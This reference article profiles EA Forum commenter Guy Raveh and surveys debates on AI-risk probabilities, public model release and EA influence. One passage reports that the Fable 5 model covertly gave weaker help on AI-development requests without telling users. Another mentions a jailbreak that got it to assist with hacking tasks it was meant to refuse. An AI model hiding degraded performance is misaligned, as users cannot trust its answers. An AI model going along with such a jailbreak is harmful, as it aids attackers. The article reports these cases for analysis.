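# Guy Raveh on AI risk and concentrated influence in effective altruism

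## Guy Raveh and the effective altruism debate over AI

Guy Raveh is a mathematician who has written on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2021, mostly in comments on other people's posts. Some are short criticisms of how effective altruists reason about the dangers of AI, who gets to study the most capable models, and who holds money and influence in the movement. Raveh now describes themselves as mostly inactive on the site.

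Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. It took shape around 2010, and its early advice was largely about donating to charity where the evidence showed that a donation would save or improve the most lives, however far away. Much of the movement's debate happens on the EA Forum, its main public discussion site, where users post, comment and vote. Votes add to the karma score of posts, comments and users, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. A high score therefore mostly shows that regular users liked something. Jokes score very well, and karma is a poor guide to whether users thought a post or comment was right.

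### How AI rose among the movement's causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how few people are working on it, and how much difference extra work would make. Global health did well on that test, and some effective altruists came to think that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, did too. An existential catastrophe would mean the loss of all future generations, so if they count morally, even a small reduction in the risk is very valuable.

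Effective altruists became concerned about AI through the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. If such a system pursued goals its makers had not intended, and people could no longer correct it, it might cause an existential catastrophe. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Very few people did that work when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, which made it attractive by the movement's own test. The stakes are so large that the argument holds even if the probability of disaster is modest, but that probability still has to be estimated, and there is no record of past AGIs to base an estimate on.

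The shift is clear at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It initially gave advice across many causes, but in 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, writes that AI safety has become a field with its own institutions and that AI safety groups often displace EA groups on university campuses. He reports that some people, many of them already working on AI, see EA as a legacy movement that can fade away without much loss, while others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill argues instead that EA should take on the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well, as a major focus but far from the only one.

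He lists five current causes: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, the risk of engineered or natural pandemics, and "meta" work on the movement itself. His illustrative new list keeps all five and adds eleven, including the character and welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups, AI-driven persuasion and the governance of space. Under his proposal, causes outside the classic ones would make up perhaps 30 per cent or more of what EA courses teach, and about 15 per cent of the movement's people would work on them, with that share rising later. Around half of the movement's online debate would be about the transition to a post-AGI society.

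MacAskill's main argument is that the new areas are neglected. He writes that a technical safety researcher can start at around $1 million a year, including equity, while most of the new areas have hardly any career routes into them. He also thinks that EA has lost its intellectual direction and that these unsettled questions would revive it. He concedes that the new fields can't yet absorb many people, and that someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover very high will find his first two arguments weak, since little else matters to that person. He also concedes a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI won't arrive within ten years, and he treats his own focus as a plan for the next five.

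MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as one cause among several. He sees it as a set of predictions about the world, with consequences for most things anyone might care about, including how the world's poorest people fare. That seems right if the predictions are good, but if they are bad, the error affects the whole budget instead of one part of it. Some long-standing forum users object to the turn toward AI on roughly these grounds. They doubt that AGI is near, and they feel that talk of it has crowded out the movement they joined.

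### Raveh's background and posts

Raveh's forum profile lists a master's degree in applied mathematics and theoretical machine learning, and a PhD in progress at the University of Reading, in a doctoral programme on the mathematics of climate. According to the Mathematics for Our Future Climate CDT's page *Guy Raveh*, the PhD project is about cause and effect in climate models. Standard causal diagrams can show one variable acting directly on another, but they work less well when several variables together produce an effect that none of them has alone, as happens with ocean circulation and sea ice. Raveh plans to extend the mathematics to cover such combinations, test it on simplified models of the ocean and atmosphere, then move to realistic ones.

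That is not AI safety research, and it gives Raveh no special authority on when AGI will come, but it is relevant to their doubts about how the movement uses probability. Raveh accepts Bayesian reasoning, the revision of probabilities as evidence comes in, as correct mathematics, but thinks that EA uses it in the wrong places. Any error in that view is not due to unfamiliarity with the tools.

Raveh also co-wrote the *EA Israel Community Survey* (Kadosh, Raveh and colleagues, 2021), which reported on two questionnaires that EA Israel sent out in late 2020, a short one for its newsletter readers and social media followers and a longer one for active members. Among respondents with a significant income, 62 per cent gave regularly to effective organisations, and about half of all respondents had first heard of effective altruism through EA Israel. Most felt positive about making further changes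 to their lives along EA lines, but most had not yet done so. The *EA Israel Community Survey* gives this as a reason for the group to help people over "the last mile". People who answer a group's survey are usually its keener followers, so the 62 per cent figure probably overstates giving among the wider membership.

The survey, which scored 38, is one of seven posts on Raveh's profile. The earliest, *Announcing "Naming What We Can"!* (Kadosh, EdoArad and colleagues, 2021), came out on 1 April 2021 and introduced a new institution that would rename every EA organisation, whether or not it had asked. The title plays on Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Raveh was one of seven named authors, so it isn't clear which jokes are theirs. One entry proposed calling OpenAI "ProprietaryAI", with ClosedAI, UnalignedAI, MisalignedAI and MalignantAI as later stages.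 The post also estimated that the project would do net harm, because of a small chance that it would end the EA movement, then said its authors would ignore the estimate. In the comments, Raveh suggested renaming the forum the "Ecosystem for Effective Karma", or EEK. The post scored 376.

Two brief posts followed in 2022. On 12 August Raveh asked how independent researchers get resources that universities normally supply, such as paywalled articles, computing power and money for conferences. Raveh explained that they were considering independent work on AI alignment, at least for some months. The question scored 7. On 20 December they shared a *Guardian* article about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. The exchange had collapsed the month before and was trying to recover donations it had made to politicians and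 charities. That post scored 15.

*EA is now scandal-constrained*, a joke about the movement's bad press, followed on 1 April 2024 and scored 235. A page for Raveh's quick takes (short informal posts) dates from 21 July 2024 and has a score of 7.

The latest item, Raveh's (2026) *Introducing the Welfare Shrimp Project*, was posted on 1 April 2026 and scored 28. It inverts the name of a real charity, the Shrimp Welfare Project, and parodies an EA impact estimate by proposing to use shrimp to make humans happy. Raveh assumes that each of the roughly 25 trillion shrimp caught every year cheers up one person, which gives 25 trillion happy people, whereas existing programmes can reach only the nine billion or so who exist. Raveh therefore concludes that the intervention is a thousand times as good as the best charities. Every figure has a citation except the assumed one person per shrimp, and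 the absurdity lies in multiplying by it anyway. AI does not come up in the post, but readers who know Raveh's comments on probability will recognise the target.

Three of Raveh's seven listed posts are April Fools' satire, an established genre on the EA Forum. The site's *April Fools' Day* listing also includes *Open Asteroid Impact*, which appeared on the same day as Raveh's 2024 joke and scored 287 points. Raveh's three jokes account for 639 of the roughly 700 points that the seven posts have received.

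Raveh's total karma stood at 4,857 in June 2026. Even if the profile credits Raveh with every point on the co-written posts, the seven posts account for only about a seventh of that. The rest must come from comments, as does nearly everything Raveh has said about AI. None of the listed posts is a full-length essay against AI-risk work, and the only one directly about AI safety is a request for help in doing it. Comments are replies, often only a few sentences long, and they leave out whatever both people already agree on, so they are unlikely to contain the definitions and qualifications of a worked-out position.

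### Why Raveh withdrew

Raveh writes in their profile that they are inactive because "racism, Rationality and weirdness in the movement" became so bad that they gave up on it. The capital R suggests they mean the movement described in Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community*, which formed around blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, and first became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to use reason to avoid cognitive biases, and many share an interest in probability, effective altruism and existential risk from AGI. A person can reject that community's manners and habits of thought without rejecting rationality in the ordinary sense. Some EA Forum users worry that critics confuse the two and, in distancing themselves from the community, will also abandon careful reasoning about evidence.

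The profile names no events, but two of Raveh's exchanges from 2023 give some idea of what they objected to.

In January of that year Bostrom published *Apology for an Old Email*, about an email he had written as a student in 1996 that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He explained that he had heard somebody was searching the archives of an old mailing list for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He also left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and affirmed that all people count equally.

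Forum users argued about this at great length. Raveh said in a brief comment that people were angry about Bostrom's new letter, not merely about something he had written 26 years earlier. Raveh read the letter as showing that Bostrom still held racist and eugenicist ideas. Other users heavily downvoted the comment. One of them sympathised with Raveh's aim of keeping racism out of EA but thought that Bostrom was probably not racist and that the movement should get on with its priorities. A commenter under *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* went further and was glad that Bostrom had not adjusted his beliefs to fit in.

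Raveh was right that the complaint concerned the letter as well as the email. Bostrom condemned the slur more plainly than he withdrew the claim about intelligence, and many critics said so at the time. Whether the letter shows racist views is harder to judge, because that requires inferring a motive from what he declined to say. Oxford University, Bostrom's employer, investigated and accepted that he was not a racist.

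The other exchange, which bears on Rationality, arose from a dispute over how an EA-linked organisation had treated two former workers, known on the forum as Alice and Chloe. A user from the Bay Area wrote that in Rationalist circles, people who regret an agreement they entered freely are generally told they should have shown more agency. Raveh called this a terrible norm. On reflection, Raveh admitted they had liked a similar norm in their university department, where students could take a course without the prerequisites at their own risk, but thought it had "no place in broader society", least of all in personal relationships. The profile does not explain "weirdness".

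Raveh's impatience with Rationalist habits extends to AI. They once asked why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit which holds that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, set out its main views in LessWrong posts rather than in peer-reviewed journals or the press, when it needed to persuade policymakers and the public. Another user replied that nobody can publish in such places on demand, and that journals are ten to a hundred times slower than a newspaper with a friendly journalist. Raveh answered that MIRI had held these views for decades, so the wait could hardly be the obstacle. In 2025 two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, took their case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book addresses Raveh's question about audience, but it doesn't put the argument through peer review, which Raveh had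 also asked for.

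## Doubts about the probabilities behind AI-risk priorities

Raveh's fullest comments on how effective altruists use probability are three short replies under *EAs Should Use Less Bayesian Reasoning*, which James Brobin, a writer and software engineer, posted on the EA Forum some time between late March and early August 2026. The replies don't mention AI, but they presumably apply to it among other topics, because Brobin gives predictions of when AGI will arrive as probably the most common example of the reasoning he criticises.

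### Priors, updating and expected value

A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before seeing new evidence. Bayesian updating revises it using Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If someone gives a claim odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

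People can also be unsure how probable something is. Their prior is then a spread of possible values, which is narrower the more they know.

When they have to act, they use expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives is as bad as the certain loss of a thousand.

### What Brobin and Raveh each argued

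Brobin thinks that people who know very little about a subject guess arbitrarily, that most people forecast badly anyway, and that they anchor on numbers given by prominent people. They also hardly ever give a probability below 0.1 per cent, even when the true figure may be far lower.

Raveh's comments were prompted by Brobin's argument that updating can't correct an arbitrary starting probability. Brobin imagines someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to a pandemic killing more than a billion people this century, when the true figure is one in ten million. One piece of news might bring their estimate down to 1 per cent, but they would need an overwhelming amount of information to reach the true figure. By Bayes' theorem, they would need about six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times likelier if no such pandemic is coming. That isn't an absurd amount, but it is hard to say where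 the evidence would come from. Brobin later added that the post would have been better framed as reasons to lower confidence in Bayesian estimates than as an attack on Bayesianism.

Another user objected that people who know their guess is weak should start with a very wide prior, and that updating will then bring them as close as they like to the right answer. Raveh responded that this leaves open whether enough evidence will arrive "within the relevant time frame" to make updating from a very wrong, or just very wide, prior useful rather than harmful.

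The other user accepted that as fair, but asked what the alternative was in practice. They also said that a narrow, wrong prior is a mistake within Bayesian reasoning, not an argument against it. Raveh disagreed, objecting to a system that allows and even encourages people to "pretend to know things". Raveh did not dispute the mathematics and thought the method useful in some contexts, but "not the contexts EA uses it for."

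Raveh gives no numbers in the thread and does not claim that the risk from AI is low. Neither does Brobin, who has written elsewhere of having no strong view either way on an AI takeover.

Raveh had made a similar joke two years earlier. Under Raveh's 2024 April Fools' post, *EA is now scandal-constrained*, another user proposed that the movement base its strategy and grants on "vibes and relationships". Raveh crossed out those words and wrote "imaginary Bayesian updates". Users of the forum were already arguing about this before then. Its topic page on *Bayesian epistemology* lists Chris Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, from April 2019, and Anthony DiGiovanni's case against precise Bayesianism, from January 2025.

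### How a very wide prior behaves

The following example is this reference's own, not Raveh's. One user in the thread suggested that honest uncertainty might range from one in a million to one in two, and admitted to making the numbers up. If those are the limits for the yearly chance of some catastrophe, and the prior is log-uniform, meaning that every tenfold step in the range is equally likely, then the yearly chance is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 per cent as between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent.

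For a log-uniform prior between *a* and *b*, the median is √(*ab*) and the mean is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). Here the median is about 0.07 per cent and the mean is about 3.8 per cent, more than fifty times as high. Values above 10 per cent have an eighth of the probability but account for four fifths of the mean, so decisions based on expected value depend mostly on the upper tail.

The mean also depends heavily on where that tail stops. Lowering the top limit from 50 per cent to 5 per cent reduces the mean to about 0.5 per cent. If the top limit stays at 50 per cent, making the bottom limit a thousand times lower only reduces the mean to 2.5 per cent.

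Years without the catastrophe count most strongly against high estimates of its yearly probability. Ten such years would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance if that probability were 50 per cent, but would be almost certain if it were one in a million.

| | Median yearly chance | Mean yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.07% | 3.8% |
| After 10 quiet years | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| After 100 quiet years | 0.008% | 0.1% |
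| After 10 quiet years, if the danger needs a technology that does not exist yet | 0.07% | 3.8% |

In the last row, a quiet year was certain whatever the true figure, so people can't learn anything about the figure from it. Likewise, they can't learn about AGI from the fact that it has not killed anyone so far, though they can learn about it in other ways. Raveh's question about the time frame seems strongest here.

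### Replies to Raveh

The user who defended wide priors was right about the mathematics. A wide prior narrows as long as the evidence depends on the true value, and in the example it loses its most extreme values within a decade. A wide prior is also nearly the opposite of pretending to know things, since it shows the person's ignorance.

Raveh's complaint fits better with a habit that another commenter called "fake pop-bayes". People announce a single number, such as a 10 per cent chance of apocalypse, and adjust it with the news, without writing down a distribution or using Bayes' formula. This misuses the method, but Raveh answers that the system encourages the misuse. That claim about how effective altruists behave is plausible, but nobody in the thread had data on it. One user suggested an experiment to test whether people who use Bayesian reasoning do any better than others.

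Some users blame the decision rule, since Bayesian inference yields probabilities and maximising expected value is only one way of acting on them. They see nothing wrong with the wide prior in the example, but object to reducing it to 3.8 per cent and spending money on that basis. A commenter illustrated how averages can mislead with a hypothetical in which seven-year-olds are asked how gravity changes with distance. Suppose 60 per cent pick the correct exponent of −2, 20 per cent pick −20 and 20 per cent pick −200. The average is −45.2, which is nonsense, and the sensible conclusion is that the children don't know.

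Saying what should replace expected value is much harder. One suggestion was to keep the whole interval of probabilities, accept that this leaves expected value undefined, and choose actions that look good across the range, such as keeping options open. Another user doubted that keeping options open is reliably good either. A third idea, bracketing, is to base decisions on the consequences one can assess, such as the lives that malaria nets save, and set the rest aside.

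Raveh proposed no alternative. They also need probabilities, since they have said elsewhere that the case for releasing AI models depends partly on how likely current work is to produce a dangerous one. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing not to act on a risk also assumes that it is small.

### The argument from a 1 per cent chance

Some arguments for working on AI risk need only a probability that isn't tiny. The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a deliberately minimal one in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He thinks that humanity will eventually develop artificial superintelligence, that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1 per cent chance of this within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He argues that even a 1 per cent chance of such a technology within a decade is a credible near-term risk that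 warrants urgent research and precautions. He leaves open which precautions, because he is arguing against people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all.

His 1 per cent is the chance that the technology arrives, which is higher than the chance that it causes a catastrophe. If the technology then had a one in ten chance of causing one, the risk would be 0.1 per cent. That is still a lot when everyone could die, so his conclusion still holds.

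A forum user and AI researcher called fergusq rejected the 1 per cent figure, arguing that any given decade has a far smaller chance of producing superintelligence. Fergusq saw little or no evidence that this decade is special, because language models lack abilities that general intelligence would need. Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that has already seen surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon. Fergusq thought fast early progress proved little, because Ada Lovelace and her contemporaries were excited about computing in 1843, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell replied that a 99 per cent chance of AI progress hitting a similar obstacle is compatible with everything he had said. He added that the present would surely be among the hundred greatest periods of progress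 in computer science before superintelligence.

David Mathers, who works on forecasting, roughly estimated the chance of AGI in the coming decade at 0.5 per cent. He started with a 25 per cent chance within a hundred years, spread it evenly to get 2.5 per cent per decade, and divided that by five for the coming decade. He still thought the result was worth worrying about, though he conceded that 25 per cent might be far too high. He also strongly agreed that AGI probably won't arrive within ten years, and he gives his own money to animal welfare.

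Yarrow Bouchard made an objection close to Raveh's. If a decade passes without AGI, someone who gave it a 2 per cent chance can still think they were right, and so can someone who gave it 0.002 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, a decade without AGI would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.02. It would favour 0.002 per cent over a forecast of 60 per cent by a factor of 2.5, which is still modest.

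Very low estimates have the same problem, since people can also pretend to know that a risk is negligible. Vasco Grilo put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, and said he was not aware of any quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. He didn't offer any modelling for his own number there either.

The philosopher David Thorstad had attacked this style of argument two weeks before Chappell's post, in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). His main target was claims about an enormous and valuable far future. He argued that anyone can name endless high-stakes possibilities, including one in which everybody must listen to Christmas carols for ever. Most of them must have minuscule probabilities, because they can't all be true. Anyone who wants others to accept a 1 per cent probability for a strong claim should therefore give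 evidence for it. Chappell replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own low prior as the default.

Thorstad's objection is strong against a chain of assumptions about the next million years, but weaker against the prediction that AGI will arrive, because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

Another of fergusq's objections applies even if Chappell is right about the 1 per cent. In fergusq's view, effective altruists should spend their money elsewhere, because AI companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously and nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that does not exist. Chappell's argument doesn't settle that, because it is about whether the risk deserves anyone's attention.

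### Evidence about capability and evidence about catastrophe

Some of the evidence Raveh asked about has since become available. In January 2026 the forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* criticized people who expect AGI soon for using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. One of its examples was the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The post objected that METR's tasks come from a limited domain, largely programming, where a computer can check the answers, so rapid progress on them is not evidence of progress elsewhere.

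One commenter thought this set the wrong standard, because keeping to the status quo is also a decision that people have to make with whatever evidence they have. The commenter agreed that advocates of AI work often do not shrink very uncertain estimates enough, but saw a difference between weak evidence and no evidence.

The evidence is now much stronger. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which partly answers the complaint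 about a limited domain. These results make it hard to defend putting the chance of AGI within ten years far below 1 per cent.

The risk of catastrophe from AGI is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. METR's results bear mainly on the first of these, because a time horizon does not measure whether a model would pursue goals its makers never intended, or whether people could still correct it if it did. Suppose the results move someone from a 1 per cent chance of arrival to 50 per cent, and that this person's uncertainty about the second chance is as wide as the prior in the worked example, which has a mean of 3.8 per cent. The overall risk rises from about 0.04 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Real evidence supports that fifty-fold increase, but the 3.8 per cent still comes almost entirely from a guessed upper limit. To narrow the uncertainty about the second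 chance, researchers would have to study how AI models behave, and their findings would help only as far as current models resemble the dangerous ones.

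## The case for letting outsiders study AI companies' models

Raveh has also argued about who should get to study how AI models behave, in a handful of short replies under quick takes by a forum user called technoliberal. The replies are about the models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They mention Fable, a model Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, and the company's coming stock-market listing, so they probably date from that summer. Raveh's opponent thought it irresponsible to release models with such strong hacking skills, but Raveh maintained that public release was "the correct way to get any chance of good alignment research".

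### The exchange

Raveh starts from the fact that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI. They think the best hope is that current models are close enough to an AGI that trying to align them will teach us something about aligning one. Raveh argues that Anthropic has too few researchers to do this alone and that, because the problem is global, people everywhere should have the chance to work on it. They think people outside AI research can contribute too, since researchers need to hear from people who use AI and people affected by its decisions.

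Raveh disputes who should control alignment work here, and assumes the work is worth doing. Someone who thought it pointless would have no reason to want more people doing it.

The opponent didn't see how wider access would help. They thought alignment researchers were short of ideas about where to begin, and that more data wouldn't give them any. Experts were the most likely to have such ideas, while the public would mostly come up with better jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Billions of users would include hundreds of thousands of bad actors, so a company should fix every jailbreak it can before releasing a model, and would do better not to release it at all. The opponent put the chance that current models could achieve AGI at perhaps 4 per cent and asked what anyone would gain from taking that risk besides money. They also compared advanced AI to nuclear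 weapons, which should have as few owners as possible.

Raveh answered that an argument from expertise would justify access for all AI researchers, but the opponent was defending it only for those at Anthropic. That seems right, but it is a weaker reply to the argument from bad actors, because a company can vet its own staff much more easily than a whole profession. The opponent's nuclear comparison would also rule out Anthropic, a private company, because the opponent said it would be ridiculous to let private companies own or even use nuclear weapons.

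A third user agreed with Raveh in principle that AI companies shouldn't do this work alone. But they pointed out that a commercial release selects people by how much they can spend on credits, which has little to do with how good they are at alignment.

Raveh also asked how anyone could fix every possible jailbreak, and whether fears about current models justified crippling research into the safety of future ones. Raveh's answer was "maybe", depending on how bad current models are for society ("pretty bad", in Raveh's view) and how likely current work is to produce an AI that threatens humanity's existence.

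If that second probability is high, meaning current work is likely to lead to a dangerous AI, Raveh sees more reason to let many people study today's models, while the opponent sees more reason to restrict access to them. But withholding a model doesn't eliminate the 4 per cent, because Anthropic has already built the model and can go on developing it. The case for release therefore depends on whether it would raise or lower the danger, and by how much.

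The value of release depends heavily on whether public access makes AGI safer or more dangerous, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that the 4 per cent is right, that the resulting AGI would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that research made possible by public access would cut that chance to 9.9 per cent. Release would then reduce the risk of extinction by 0.004 percentage points, saving about 330,000 lives in expectation, which would outweigh a lot of cybercrime. If public access instead made companies race harder and raised the chance to 10.1 per cent, release would cause about 330,000 deaths in expectation. Nobody in the thread had evidence on which is more likely, and Raveh's doubts about made-up probabilities also apply to this calculation.

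### A service or published weights

A company can release a model publicly in two ways. It can let anyone use the model as a service, which runs on the company's computers and behind its filters, or it can publish the weights (the numbers the model learns in training) so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Raveh doesn't specify which, but probably means a service, because Anthropic sells its Claude models that way and the thread's discussion of safeguards and credits only makes sense for a service.

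Raveh's reasons, though, support giving outsiders more access than they get by using a model as a service. Users of a service can put the model in many situations and record what it does, but they generally can't retrain it by a new method or examine its internal workings, which are large parts of trying to align a model.

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built open language models, argued for releasing model weights after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. Its members said that some important safety research needs the model itself, and that researchers with little money could do this work only if somebody released one. They also thought that withholding the technology would not stop well-funded bad actors, who could build their own. But they were confident partly because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a disaster. They said they would not release a model of unprecedented size,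 because no one could know what it might be capable of. By that reasoning, it would be hard to defend publishing the weights of the most capable models of 2026.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's releases that year tested the opponent's worries in practice. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair it before attackers had similar tools. Willison,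 an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

The case for restriction was strong here because the danger was specific and the partners had a job to do in the meantime, but that case was also temporary. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, reports that a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to replicate the few of Anthropic's cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify. The company used a better harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. Harnesses don't need huge amounts of data or data centres. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is less dismissive and finds a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend.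 Seven months is useful to people repairing software, but it is a poor basis for a policy of limiting these models to a few owners. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have few owners largely because the materials are scarce and hard to make.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public as a service on 9 June. Only vetted organisations got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for risky requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It had also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. They had found none in over 1,000 hours, although a UK government institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic agreed with Raveh that completely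 preventing such jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

That release lasted three days. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending the model for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that got the model to help with hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with the jailbreak addressed, according to *AISN #76*.

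This gives each side of the thread some support. The opponent had asked what would happen if the safeguards failed, and within days they did. But people outside Anthropic found the weakness, and Anthropic dealt with it in under three weeks. The company could also withdraw the model while it did so, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights. However, Amazon was already a Glasswing partner, so its researchers hardly represent the general public. They also found a way to misuse the model, and stopping misuse is a different problem from making a model's own goals safe. The episode is therefore weak evidence for Raveh's main claim, that wide access produces good alignment research.

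Anthropic has kept the same division since. In September it updated both models and made Fable 5.1 generally available. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In October it let security professionals apply for three levels of access. These arrangements show that a company can give qualified outsiders access to a model without opening it to everyone, which is roughly what Raveh's answer about expertise called for. But the access is for people who defend software or study biology, and alignment researchers need it for other reasons.

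### Limits on AI research

Another restriction on Fable 5 supports Raveh better than anything in the thread does. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes how Fable 5 deliberately gave less effective help when users asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the systems that train a model. Users would not know this was happening. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash from AI researchers within hours of the launch. The company said it was worried about speeding up AI development, but critics suspected it didn't want to help its competitors.

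Anthropic soon made the limit visible, so that users would see when Opus 4.8 had taken over. Willison welcomed this but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. Lambert, who builds open models for a living, argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. Raveh told technoliberal's readers something similar.

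The limit applied to work on making AI more capable, not to alignment research. But the two share a lot of engineering, and a hidden limit is especially bad for anyone measuring how a model behaves, because they can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or the limit. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it had a commercial interest in the outcome and decided alone what other researchers could do with its model. It also chose at first not to tell them when it was limiting their use.

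Even a generous public release policy wouldn't give outsiders access to the models that worry people most. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intends to use only internally.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, now had access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

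OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This middle course weakens the case for public release, because evaluators can examine things that no paying customer sees, without hundreds of thousands of bad actors also getting access. Both companies also concede part of Raveh's point by now accepting that their own employees shouldn't be the only people checking. But the companies still choose who gets access and on what terms. Evaluators mainly look for problems, whereas Raveh wanted many more people trying to solve them. And six people at one company are far from the "global population" Raveh had in mind, or from the users and affected people whose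 views they wanted researchers to hear.

### Alignment research on small open models

Some alignment research doesn't need access to a company's best models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models with published weights. They succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

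The result is evidence against Raveh's claim that one company has too few researchers, because a company can add agents much faster than it can hire people. It also suggests that outsiders can do useful work on models that anyone may download, without the risks of releasing the most powerful ones. But Raveh's argument already had a weak step, the hope that current models resemble AGI closely enough for us to learn about it from them. Relying on small models also requires them to resemble the large current ones.

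The failures were also well understood before the agents began, so the agents could use a score to check whether a method worked. Somebody first has to notice that a model behaves badly and work out how to measure it. People who use AI, or who live with its decisions, may well notice problems that a company's staff would miss. On this point, Raveh's case for listening to them is more convincing than Raveh's claim that the public could help solve alignment. An outsider who wanted to try the agents' approach would need a small open model, which is easy to get, and a capable agent to do the research. For most people that means paying for a service like Fable 5, and the company might class the work as AI development and send it to a weaker model.

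## Influence, expertise and money in effective altruism's institutions

Raveh, who wants people outside AI companies to work on alignment, has also questioned how much EA organisations rely on people who already agree with them. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit, had mentioned on the forum the general type of person the organisation asks for input. Raveh asked Koehler how it weighs advisers' longtermist values (the priority they give to the long-run future) against expertise in the fields it recommends. Raveh added that some people have both, but that many insightful experts are outside EA.

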